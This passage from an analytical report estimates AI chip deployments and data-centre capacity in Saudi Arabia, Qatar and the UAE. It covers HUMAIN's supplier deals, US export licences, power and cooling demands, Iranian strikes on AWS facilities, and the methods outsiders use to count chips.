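HUMAIN's cluster of AMD MI355X chips, which serves customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), is harder to size. A clue comes from Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إيه إم دي» تطوران بنية للذكاء الاصطناعي بـ250 ميغاواط في السعودية* (2026), which reports that HUMAIN and AMD had begun deploying an initial 25 MW. AMD rates the MI355X at 1,400 watts. With Epoch AI's allowance for the equipment around each chip, 25 MW would hold about 9,800 of them:

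$$\frac{25{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.4\ \text{kW} \times 1.82} \approx 9{,}800$$

This is an upper estimate, because the partners had only begun to deploy the 25 MW and much less may have been running. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called the cluster the company's largest for inference outside the United States, but that doesn't establish a minimum size without the sizes of AMD's other foreign clusters. HUMAIN's November loan from the state lender Infra is also for GPUs drawing about 25 MW. It may be paying for these same AMD chips, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

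HUMAIN's third supplier is Qualcomm, an American company best known for phone chips. HUMAIN set a target of 200 MW of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 systems, starting in 2026, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm on the deal. At LEAP, HUMAIN announced that the software company Adobe would move AI data-captioning work onto Qualcomm accelerators in HUMAIN's infrastructure. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) lists Qualcomm among the suppliers whose technology HUMAIN has deployed, but doesn't give the amount.

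There is less evidence of purchases from Groq, a start-up that designs chips for inference, than from any other supplier. Fortune (2025) named it as a HUMAIN partner but gave no chip count, and TelecomTV's overview of the LEAP announcements doesn't mention it. Nvidia has since made what Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) calls a "de facto acquisition" of Groq, and now offers a Groq processor to accompany Vera Rubin systems. HUMAIN could therefore get Groq's chips through future Nvidia orders, and a separate installation of Groq chips looks less likely than it did in 2025.

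The full 25 MW of AMD equipment and the 1.1 MW of Nvidia equipment total about 26 MW, not counting the Qualcomm systems. That is 13% of the 200 MW Amin had hoped to open by the middle of 2026. The buildings may be further along than the chips, since a data centre can have power and cooling ready before its equipment arrives.

### The October 2026 deal

In October HUMAIN and Nvidia announced an agreement for up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs. Most of these are newer Vera Rubin chips, which The National reported were still subject to final agreements. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إنفيديا» توسعان تعاونهما في السعودية بقدرة 84 ميغاواط* has the most detailed schedule. The chip counts below for the two Vera Rubin blocks are estimates, made by dividing the published total of 21,000 Vera Rubin chips in proportion to each block's power.

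| User | Chips | Power | Planned start of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN's cloud | About 6,000 B300s | 14 MW | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Unnamed American client | About 15,000 Vera Rubins | 50 MW | June 2027 |
| HUMAIN's cloud | About 6,000 Vera Rubins | 20 MW | July or August 2027 |

More than half of the chips are therefore for the American client. The rest seem to have been in HUMAIN's plans already. In September it said it would expand its Nvidia cloud from 1.1 MW to 35.1 MW by 2027, and the two cloud blocks in the October deal add exactly 34 MW. The deal settled which chips the expansion would use and added 50 MW for the client, so adding the September target to the October order would count about 12,000 chips twice.

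HUMAIN will probably need another export licence for the whole order. The ceiling of 35,000 in its 2025 licence is in GB300-equivalents, and a Vera Rubin is a faster chip. If the 6,000 B300s count as one GB300 each, the order exceeds the ceiling as soon as a Vera Rubin counts as more than 1.4 GB300s:

$$\frac{35{,}000 - 6{,}000}{21{,}000} \approx 1.4$$

Nvidia claims a much larger advantage, saying Vera Rubin can train some large models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. The chips that arrived in December 2025 presumably count against the ceiling too. HUMAIN may have obtained further licences without announcing them, or the American client could apply for its own.

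As of early December, HUMAIN does not appear to have announced that any of the 6,000 B300s are running. They are the chips to watch for now because HUMAIN has given their number, model and deployment date, which is only weeks away. If all of them come online, HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud will be almost fourteen times its September size.

### Chips for xAI, Amazon and other tenants

The largest planned clusters in Saudi Arabia are for foreign companies. The xAI site is to have more than 500 MW, enough for about 215,000 B300s or 150,000 Vera Rubins. The partners haven't published a chip count beyond the first 18,000, and a year after the announcement there is no public sign of a completed hall. The unnamed American client in the October deal could be xAI, in which case its 50 MW would be the first part of the planned 500 MW rather than an addition to it.

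Amazon's planned 150,000 GPUs in Riyadh would draw about 345 MW at the B300's rate. Amazon Web Services also expects to open a Saudi cloud region, a group of data centres that serves customers in one area, by the end of 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026). Such a region runs mostly ordinary business software, so its opening would show that Amazon has working data centres in the kingdom, but not that it has installed the 150,000 GPUs. Amazon would have to report on those separately.

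Nebius, the AI cloud company that plans to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, is expected to install its own Nvidia systems there, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. EnterpriseAM reports that DataVolt, which is working on the project with the state AI company HUMAIN, will own and operate the site. Oxagon could therefore increase the number of chips in Saudi Arabia by tens of thousands without adding any to HUMAIN's own stock.

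The dates for Oxagon also differ. In October the partners expected Nebius's share to become available in phases from the end of 2027. Weeks earlier, HUMAIN had expected the first 100 MW in 2028, according to Sharikat Mubasher (2026). Both can be right if only a small part opens in 2027.

At LEAP, HUMAIN also announced a 250 MW data centre with Together AI, an American cloud company (Gad, 2026, *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom*). AMD's first phase, the Al Moammar building contract and Infra's financing framework are also each for 250 MW or up to 250 MW. These could be four projects or several descriptions of one or two buildings, and the public descriptions don't give enough detail to tell. The safest reading is that HUMAIN has announced between 250 MW and 1 GW in total across the four.

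### From 1.9 GW to 3 GW

HUMAIN originally aimed for 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034. By October 2026 it was planning about 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, so it now plans to build earlier but reach about the same size by 2034. The older figures still circulate, and Middle East AI News used them in September. In November HUMAIN repeated the 3 GW target when it announced its loans, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

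The interim target of 1.7 GW in 2027 is the hardest to believe. Taking every project at its full announced size gives the following total:

| Project | Power |
|---|---|
| HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud | 35 MW |
| Unnamed American client | 50 MW |
| AMD, first phase | 250 MW |
| Qualcomm | 200 MW |
| Oxagon, first part | 100 MW |
| Together AI | 250 MW |
| xAI | 500 MW |
| Amazon (estimated from 150,000 GPUs) | 345 MW |
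| Total | 1,730 MW |

So HUMAIN would reach its 2027 target if all eight projects were complete within about a year and none of them overlapped. AMD's first phase alone is due to take two to three years. The target makes more sense if "capacity" means buildings and grid connections that are ready for chips, or sites under contract. HUMAIN doesn't define the term in its published targets.

In May 2026 HUMAIN began seeking contractors on a larger scale, inviting bids for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus (MEED, *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus*, 2026). A campus of that size would meet nearly the whole target for 2034. A tender is a step beyond a press release, but it comes well before construction and even longer before any chip order.

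### Qatar's agreement for 300,000 chips

Qatar had no announced chip allocation until 23 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department said it had agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to the country through 2028. This is the largest published allocation in the Gulf for a fixed period. Up to 100,000 of the chips are for Qai and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar operated by American companies, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The deal includes security requirements like those for Qatar's neighbours.

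The Commerce Department has promised to issue licences for these chips, so they are more than announced but not yet licensed. The Wall Street Journal called the deal an "order", but the department named no seller, chip model or delivery date. The newspaper also described the data centres as "owned" by the American companies, while the department wrote "operated". An American company can operate a data centre that belongs to a Qatari landlord, and possibly chips that belong to a Qatari investor, so the department's wording is more compatible with Qatar owning some of the 200,000 chips.

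The Journal compared Qatar's 300,000 chips with the 35,000 that the United States allowed Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy in 2025. This overstates Qatar's advantage, because the earlier licences covered a single state company in each country. The closest match is Qai's 100,000, which is nearly three times as many. The UAE's main buyers also no longer need licences, and the country has a reported framework for 500,000 chips a year, compared with a ceiling of roughly 140,000 a year for Qatar.

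The Qatari deal may be more generous than it looks in one respect, because its published limit counts chips regardless of their speed. Under HUMAIN's and G42's licences, a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. Unless the unpublished Qatari terms make a similar adjustment, Qatar would get more computing power by waiting for the chips of 2028, though it would have less to use in the meantime.

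The department valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars. 300,000 GB200-generation chips, with their servers and networking, would cost about $17 billion at The Next Platform's rack prices. Newer chips cost more, so the department's valuation is plausible if the buyers use most of the allowance.

### What Qai has to work with

Qai's year-old joint venture with Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, aims to invest $20 billion, but that target doesn't show how much the partners have spent. At the costs worked out for Saudi Arabia, $20 billion would pay for about 530 MW of complete data centres, including chips. Qai's 100,000 chips would need 230–330 MW, so the venture could afford all of them. Alternatively, it could build the halls for all 300,000 chips, buy Qai's share of the hardware, and leave the American companies to supply their own.

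Qatar has little data-centre capacity. The Gulf had around 1 GW installed or under construction at the end of 2024, and Alexander puts Qatar's share at 10%. That is about 100 MW, most of it for conventional cloud computing. The full 300,000 chips would need between 700 MW and 1 GW of IT power. To use them all on schedule, Qatar would have to build at least seven times its 2024 capacity by the end of 2028.

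HUMAIN's record suggests how long it takes to get chips running. Sixteen months after its launch, it had at most about 26 MW of Nvidia and AMD equipment in operation. It had a sovereign fund behind it, but for most of that time its licence was limited to 35,000 chips. Qai starts with a larger allowance, but it also has to find sites, power and customers. Neither Qai nor Brookfield appears to have announced a chip delivery or an opening date in Qatar, so no chips are publicly known to be running for Qai.

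### Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman have hardly entered the market. Together they had roughly a tenth of the Gulf's data-centre capacity at the end of 2024, about as much as Qatar alone. Bahrain moved early into conventional cloud computing. It adopted a "Cloud First" policy in 2017 and attracted Amazon Web Services, which opened the region's first hyperscale data centre there in 2019. Oman's main domestic operator is the telecoms company Omantel. Alexander attributes Kuwait's slow progress partly to a lack of attention from its leaders. None of the three has a state AI company on the scale of G42 or HUMAIN, or a publicly known order for tens of thousands of AI chips. Their universities, telecoms companies and cloud data centres may well have smaller numbers of GPUs, but no public count covers these.

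### Saudi and Qatari chips by stage

Many of these rows describe the same chips at different stages, so they can't be added up. Figures marked "est." come from the calculations above.

| Buyer or user | Chip | Number | Stage | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAUST | Grace Hopper | 2,800 | Running | October 2025 (ownership) | KAUST |
| HUMAIN | Nvidia, various | "Several hundred thousand" over five years | Announced | May 2025 | NVIDIA |
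| HUMAIN, with xAI | GB300 | 18,000 | Announced; "underway" in 2026 | May 2025 | NVIDIA |
| HUMAIN, in Saudi Arabia and the US | Nvidia, including GB300 | Up to 600,000 over three years | Announced | November 2025 | HUMAIN |
| HUMAIN | Not stated | 400,000 over four years | Announced (expected need) | February 2026 | Semafor |
| HUMAIN | GB300 or equivalent | Up to 35,000 | Licensed | November 2025 | Observer |
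| HUMAIN | Nvidia, model not stated | Not published | Delivered | December 2025 | Amwal |
| HUMAIN | B300 | 1.1 MW (est. 470) | Running | September 2026 | Ismail |
| HUMAIN, AMD and Cisco | MI355X | Not published (est. at most 9,800) | Running | August 2026 | TradeArabia |
| HUMAIN | Qualcomm | Not published; target of 200 MW | Announced; part deployed, size unknown | August 2026 | TelecomTV |
| HUMAIN | Groq | Not published | Announced; status unclear | November 2025 | Fortune |
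| HUMAIN | B300 | About 6,000 | Announced, for late 2026 | October 2026 | The National |
| HUMAIN and an unnamed US client | Vera Rubin | About 21,000 (est. 15,000 for the client) | Announced, subject to final agreements | October 2026 | The National |
| xAI | Nvidia | Not published; more than 500 MW | Announced | November 2025 | HUMAIN |
| Amazon | Nvidia | Up to 150,000 | Announced | November 2025 | HUMAIN |
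| Nebius | Nvidia | Not published; up to 50 MW | Announced (preliminary) | October 2026 | Arab News |
| Qai | "Advanced chips" | Up to 100,000 through 2028 | Announced; US has agreed to license | November 2026 | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| US-operated data centres in Qatar | "Advanced chips" | Up to 200,000 through 2028 | Announced; US has agreed to license | November 2026 | U.S. Department of Commerce |

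## Power, cooling and protection from attack

Chips in a Gulf warehouse can't be used until the utility has connected the data hall to the grid, contractors have filled and tested the cooling loops, and technicians have cabled the racks into one network. The operator then runs the machines at full load to find faulty parts. Since the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, operators have also had to protect the buildings from drones and missiles.

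### What 5 GW would add to the UAE's grid

The UAE used 173 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. Data centres took about 3 TWh of it, or 2%, according to Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*. That is an average draw of about 340 MW. A new site's yearly consumption is:

$$\text{TWh per year} = \text{IT power in GW} \times \text{PUE} \times \text{utilisation} \times 8.76$$

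Utilisation here is the site's average power draw as a share of its maximum, which the table assumes is 80%. The 8.76 is the number of hours in a year, in thousands.

| What the megawatts refer to | First 200 MW | 1 GW | 5 GW campus | Campus as share of 2025 demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 1.4 TWh | 7.0 TWh | 35 TWh | 20% |
| IT power, PUE 1.2 | 1.7 TWh | 8.4 TWh | 42 TWh | 24% |
| IT power, PUE 1.8 | 2.5 TWh | 12.6 TWh | 63 TWh | 36% |

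Wood Mackenzie expects the country's data centres to use just over 6 TWh a year by 2030, about 3 TWh more than in 2025. The campus's first 200 MW and Microsoft's separate 200 MW expansion could together use all of that growth. Once finished, Stargate UAE alone would use 7 TWh or more a year, which exceeds the forecast for the whole country. Either Wood Mackenzie expects most of the campus to come after 2030 or its forecast is too low. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, repeats the estimate but warns that data centres could take a far larger share and might require more gas turbines.

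### Gas, nuclear and solar

Gas generates 68% of the UAE's electricity and nuclear power 23%, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026). All the nuclear power comes from the Barakah plant, which has a capacity of 5.6 GW and generates about 40 TWh a year, slightly less than the campus would use at a PUE of 1.2. Barakah already serves other customers, so if the campus took its output, gas plants would have to supply them instead.

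ADNOC Gas, a subsidiary of the state oil company, says 5 GW of data-centre demand would require about 1 billion cubic feet of extra gas a day, according to PE Media Network's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix*. This implies that power plants would convert about 40% of the gas's energy into electricity. The best new plants convert about 60%, so they would need a third less gas.

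In October 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable-energy company, began building the largest solar project meant for data centres. It combines 5.2 GW of panels with a 19 GWh battery and is due in 2027. Alexander notes that Masdar first intended it to make hydrogen and ammonia for export. The battery could carry a load of 1 GW for 19 hours, so the plant might supply about a fifth of the campus's demand around the clock. A solar plant's steady output is much lower than its rated capacity because panels produce nothing at night.

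The UAE had 6.8 GW of renewable capacity at the end of 2024 and has raised its 2030 target from 14.2 to 19.8 GW, according to The National's *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (2025). Even so, Groues and McCarthy, in *Digital load, clean grid*, expect nuclear and solar to meet only about a third of demand by 2030. According to Wood Mackenzie, regulations prevent data-centre operators from speeding this up by financing new clean plants directly. At the grid's current emissions of 467.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, powering the full campus would emit about 20 million tonnes a year.

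### How much cheap power is worth

Alexander counts cheap electricity among the Gulf's main advantages, though electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. In October 2025, Saudi Arabia awarded a solar project at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour and a wind project at a record low of 1.3 cents. A gigawatt of IT power uses 8.4 TWh a year at a PUE of 1.2, so each cent per kilowatt-hour adds $84 million to the annual bill. A Gulf site that paid five cents less than an American one would save $420 million a year, which is less than the roughly $470 million of value that a gigawatt of chips loses in each month it stands idle.

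Five years of cheaper power would be worth as much as opening a data centre four or five months earlier, so the Gulf's speed may matter more than its prices. State-owned utilities there can sign long contracts and build power plants within a few years. Alexander contrasts this with the United States, where local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres. He attributes the lack of opposition in the Gulf partly to fixed electricity prices for consumers and partly to the rarity of political protest.

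Gas-fired power also costs the state more than it costs the tenant. At an export price of $10 per million British thermal units, the gas for 5 GW would be worth about $3.8 billion a year, or nearly nine cents per kilowatt-hour. A government that sells the electricity for less gives up the difference if it could have exported the gas. The war has made exporting harder. David Bellman of the analytics company SynMax argues in EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* that power has become even cheaper inside the Gulf because fuel can't get out.

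### Heat and water

The average PUE is 1.8 in the Gulf and 1.54 worldwide. Syed and colleagues use 1.8 for ordinary business data centres in hot climates and 1.2 for new hyperscale ones. The 1.2 is an assumption in their model, and G42 doesn't appear to have published a measured PUE for the Abu Dhabi campus. If a site draws 200 MW in total, a PUE of 1.2 leaves 167 MW for computing and a PUE of 1.8 leaves 111 MW. The difference would run about 24,000 Nvidia B300s.

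Liquid cooling alone may not close this gap. Alexander says it can cut cooling electricity by about 40%. Even if cooling accounted for all the overhead at a PUE of 1.8, a 40% cut would only lower the PUE to about 1.5. A new building also has to use less electricity for chillers, fans and power conversion to reach 1.2.

Evaporating water removes heat with little electricity, but the UAE has hardly any fresh water to spare. Syed and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling uses 1.8 to 3.0 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. At 3.0 litres, a cluster of 1,024 H100s would use 34.3 million litres a year. They equate this with the needs of 940 people using 100 litres a day each. UAE residents use more than 500, so the cluster would use about as much as 190 residents. At the same 3.0 litres per kilowatt-hour, 5 GW of IT power would use 131 billion litres a year, about as much as 720,000 residents.

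Immersion cooling, which submerges the servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, would cut water use by 98% in the same model. The data-centre company XDS already uses it in Riyadh and Jeddah without any cooling water. But the heat still has to go into the outside air, which can reach 50°C in Abu Dhabi. Fans and chillers must work harder in hotter air, so a site that saves water may use more electricity.

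Syed and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which data centres need more desalinated water, and desalination needs more energy. The effect is probably small. Modern desalination plants use roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of water, so supplying 3 litres for each kilowatt-hour of computing adds only about 1% to the electricity used. Older plants that boil seawater use several times as much energy.

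### Which data centres Iran struck

All the confirmed damage is to Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites or to a building that hosts AWS equipment. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails.

| Date (2026) | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | UAE | Drones hit two AWS facilities |
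| 1–2 March | Bahrain | A drone struck close to an AWS facility and damaged it |
| 24 March | Bahrain | Drone activity disrupted AWS again |
| April | Bahrain | A second availability zone failed, which made the whole region unavailable |
| 18 and 21 July | Askar, Bahrain | Iran hit a telecoms company's data centre that houses AWS equipment |
| 22 and 24 July | Zallaq, Bahrain | Iran hit an Amazon data centre |

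AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire in the UAE. On 2 March it confirmed the drone strikes, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Alexander counts one direct hit in the UAE and one near miss, but AWS reported two direct hits. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Banks, payment platforms and other services lost access.

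The damage in July is less certain. Bloomberg compared Iran's photographs with European satellite images and confirmed damage at both places, but the satellite images were too coarse to show its extent. The headline of Clubic's French report on Bloomberg's findings, *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*, says Iran destroyed the sites, which goes further than the evidence. AWS customers had already lost use of the Bahrain region in April.

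The outages have lasted much longer than an ordinary fault takes to repair. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to data held only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones, and promised its next Bahrain update in early 2027. In an update quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, AWS wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

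These regions mainly provided conventional cloud services, and AWS hasn't disclosed whether it lost any AI chips. The attacks are therefore better evidence of how long a Gulf data centre can stay out of service than of how many chips were destroyed. The chips at a gigawatt AI site would lose about $2.8 billion in value during a six-month outage, even if every one survived.

### Why large AI sites are attractive targets

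A big data centre is easy to see from the air and can't move. Damage to a substation, the cooling equipment or the network cables can stop a whole hall, even if the chips aren't hit. If the campus's first 200 MW held 86,000 GB300s, the upper estimate, the hardware would be worth about $4.8 billion at The Next Platform's rack prices, while an attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars.

American involvement increases the risk of attack. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iranian media also threatened sites belonging to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and others. Export rules make it easiest to bring chips into the UAE when an American company receives them, but an American operator gives Iran a reason to attack the data center.

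The Abu Dhabi campus has both problems. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The base's air defences may help protect the campus, but weapons aimed at the base could also hit it.

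Spreading the chips over several sites would limit the damage from any one strike. Inference would lose little performance because it can run on separate groups of chips, and it seems to be most of what the UAE's chips do now. Large training runs, however, need the chips close together, and each extra site needs its own substation, cooling, guards and air defence. AWS had already spread its equipment across availability zones, but this design protects less against an enemy who can strike several zones in the same war than against a fire or a local power cut.

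According to Reuters, Emirati officials are also considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Some halls could go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, could go inside mountains in the north of the country. Alexander suggests that underground halls would also be easier to cool. But most of the heat comes from the chips and has to leave through equipment on the surface, which drones could still reach.

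### Insurance

There is little public evidence on what insurers have done. Elizabeth Heyes, a researcher cited by the Middle East Political and Economic Institute, found that many cyber-insurance policies in the Gulf exclude or limit cover for war and state-sponsored attacks. Drone damage would normally fall under property insurance, which often excludes war too, so owners have to buy separate cover or bear the loss. Steve Witkoff, a US presidential envoy, said in March that the Gulf carried a "risk premium" because its data centres might be "blown up", but he gave no figure.

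Even a modest war-insurance premium of 1.1% of the site's value a year would cost the $38 billion gigawatt site in the earlier example about $420 million annually, as much as the site saves if its power is five cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper. A sovereign wealth fund can carry the risk itself, but private lenders usually insist on insurance, so the cost falls hardest on the outside investment that HUMAIN is trying to attract.

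Strikes hit only three of the Gulf's 233 data centres in March, according to MEPEI, but that count gives a small server room the same weight as a hyperscale site. An insurer would also want to know whether Iran chooses targets by size and American ownership. The strikes so far suggest that it considers ownership, at least.

### Did the war slow the building?

Gulf companies say the war didn't slow their data centre projects. In September, Khazna, which is building the campus, said it still planned to start the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter. It had seen no slowdown in demand, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an Arabic version of a Bloomberg report. HUMAIN also said it was on schedule, and Microsoft expected to open its Saudi cloud region in November. Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion venture in Qatar a week after the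 first strikes, and in July MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest AI investment funds ever.

Actual progress has been slower. In September HUMAIN was still far short of its mid-year target, so its record is hard to describe as "on schedule". By early December, no opening had been announced for the campus's first phase. The war is one possible cause, but export licences and ordinary construction problems also delay data centres.

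Foreign partners have been more careful in their promises. Around the start of September, Amazon said it would provide up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia's first "AI zone" by 2028. That would power about 22,000 B300s, a seventh of the 150,000 GPUs in its November 2025 plan. The 50 MW may be only a first stage, but it is the part Amazon has set a date for. An adviser at FTI Capital Advisors told Bloomberg that some international investors were continuing almost as before, while others preferred to wait.

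Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, expects hyperscalers to spread their data centres more widely as a hedge. He warned that without their long-term commitments, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech buildings without servers. OpenAI has cut back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries and dropped the name from newer projects, but it says it is still making good progress in the UAE. The cuts are therefore weak evidence that it wants to leave the UAE.

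404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that AWS advised customers after the March strikes to restore their systems elsewhere, "ideally in Europe". Most customers in Bahrain had left before AWS's Bahrain region failed in April. AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment and remains committed to the UAE and Bahrain, but customers who have rebuilt their systems in Europe have less reason to return.

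The war has also made data-centre hardware more expensive everywhere. Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and a disruption at the Saudi petrochemical complex in Jubail reduced the supply of resin for circuit boards. EnterpriseAM reports that the price of copper foil, another material in those boards, rose by about 30%. American builders also pay these higher prices, so the increases don't put the Gulf at a particular disadvantage.

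### The attacks on Riyadh

Alexander suggested that the war might favour Saudi Arabia, which had suffered fewer attacks, and especially its Red Sea coast, far from Iran. But on 10 October the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's international airport and killed 13 people. It was the deadliest attack on the kingdom in more than a decade. The airport closed, and nine days later the organisers of the Future Investment Initiative, Saudi Arabia's annual conference for attracting foreign capital, postponed it to 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Saudi flagship investment conference pushed to 2027 after Houthi attacks*.

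No data centre is publicly known to have been damaged in these attacks. The closure of the airport still matters to HUMAIN, which has been building in Riyadh since 2025. A new hall needs imported racks and foreign engineers to install them, so Bellman's point that data centres don't depend on global shipping holds only once they are running. A consultant to Saudi firms told AFP that executives were very hesitant to travel to Riyadh.

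Saudi state funding continued, including through Aramco's and Infra's November deals with HUMAIN, but foreign tenants face a harder choice. Nebius's preliminary agreement is for Oxagon, in the far north-west of the country, which Alexander considers the best site for avoiding attacks from Iran or Yemen. But Hindustan Times' *Yemen's Houthis claim attacks on Saudi Aramco site* reports that on 19 October the Houthis also claimed to have hit an Aramco facility at Yanbu, farther south on the same coast. Saudi Arabia had not confirmed the claim at the time.

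## How outsiders estimate the stocks

Public evidence suggests that between 7,000 and 69,000 AI chips were running in the UAE in early December 2026, and between 4,000 and 24,000 in Saudi Arabia. The ranges are wide because outsiders can't count running chips directly, so they count promises, permits, megawatts or sales and guess how many running chips those represent.

### Adding up announcements

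The easiest method is to add up the chips announced in press releases. The total is roughly what buyers and sellers hope to install, which can be far from what they have installed, as HUMAIN's first year and a half showed.

A tally of headlines would count HUMAIN's first 18,000 GB300s three times and could include Aleria's chips for the United States. It can also be too low, because some buyers, including Aleria, haven't published the size of the systems they run.

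Announced plans also go out of date. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes smaller, hardened sites that could replace the UAE's single campus. If they do, G42 will probably announce them one by one, and anyone who adds them to the original 5 GW will count the same capacity twice.

### Licences and the China records

An export licence is better evidence than a press release because a government has approved a specific quantity for a specific buyer. But the licence sets only the maximum the buyer may receive, and deliveries can be far lower.

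Licences for chip sales to China are the best illustration. Licence records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export-control act to publish the records for AI chips going to Chinese companies. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. BIS's tables, dated 11 May, mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

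In May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy Nvidia's H200, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that H200 shipments had started but that the number was "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Nvidia told Reuters that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

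The approved quantities look more like a standard cap than orders based on each company's needs. Seven of the approvals that EconoTimes lists are for exactly 75,000 chips each, for buyers as different as the e-commerce company Alibaba and the ride-hailing company DiDi. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, and AMD's MI325X is faster, so counting the approvals as deliveries would have overstated China's stock by at least 879,000 H100-equivalents, or about 6% of the world's total in January 2026.

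The tables don't cover anything after 11 May, so some of the AMD chips may have shipped later. China is also an extreme case, because the seller changed its mind. G42 and HUMAIN did receive chips after they got their licences, and the ceiling of 35,000 GB300-equivalents each is a reasonable upper limit on their early deliveries. For G42, that limit applies only until its exemption in July 2026.

### Dividing power by power per chip

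Most estimates for a particular site start from its electricity supply:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip}}$$

Power per chip has to include the chip's share of the processors, memory, switches and fans around it. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that a 72-chip GB300 system draws about 140 kilowatts (kW), according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. That is 1.9 kW per chip, so the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 1,400 systems, or 100,000 chips.

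The earlier estimate of 86,000 chips for the same 200 MW used HUMAIN's October 2026 order, in which 14 MW supplies about 6,000 B300s, or 2.3 kW a chip. TrendForce's figure is lower, and most of the difference probably comes from equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage and the wider network. Epoch AI adds 14% for this equipment, which would raise TrendForce's figure to 2.2 kW a chip.

| Basis | Power per chip | Chips in 200 MW | Power for Qatar's 300,000 chips |
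|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 system alone (TrendForce) | 1.9 kW | 103,000 | 0.58 GW |
| GB300 system plus Epoch AI's 14% | 2.2 kW | 90,000 | 0.67 GW |
| HUMAIN's B300 order | 2.3 kW | 86,000 | 0.70 GW |
| HUMAIN's Vera Rubin order | 3.3 kW | 60,000 | 1.0 GW |

Qatar's allocation would therefore need about 0.6 to 1 GW of IT power. The upper end is more likely, because the agreement runs through 2028 and most of the chips will probably be Vera Rubins or newer.

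The result is the number of chips a site has room for, whether or not they have been installed. If a source doesn't say whether its megawatt figure covers IT power or the whole site, Epoch AI assumes that a site's maximum draw is 1.2 times its IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for other operators. A site with a maximum draw of 200 MW would then have 167 MW for computing if a hyperscaler runs it, or 143 MW if another operator does.

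Electricity consumption is an even worse starting point than capacity. Large AI data centres use on average only 60–80% of the power they are built for, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, so dividing their consumption by the power per chip gives too few chips. For a whole country, the same method gives too many. The UAE's data centres drew about 340 MW on average in 2025. At a PUE of 1.8, that leaves 189 MW for computing, enough for 81,000 B300s. But most of that power ran ordinary cloud servers, and hardly any B300s can have been in the country.

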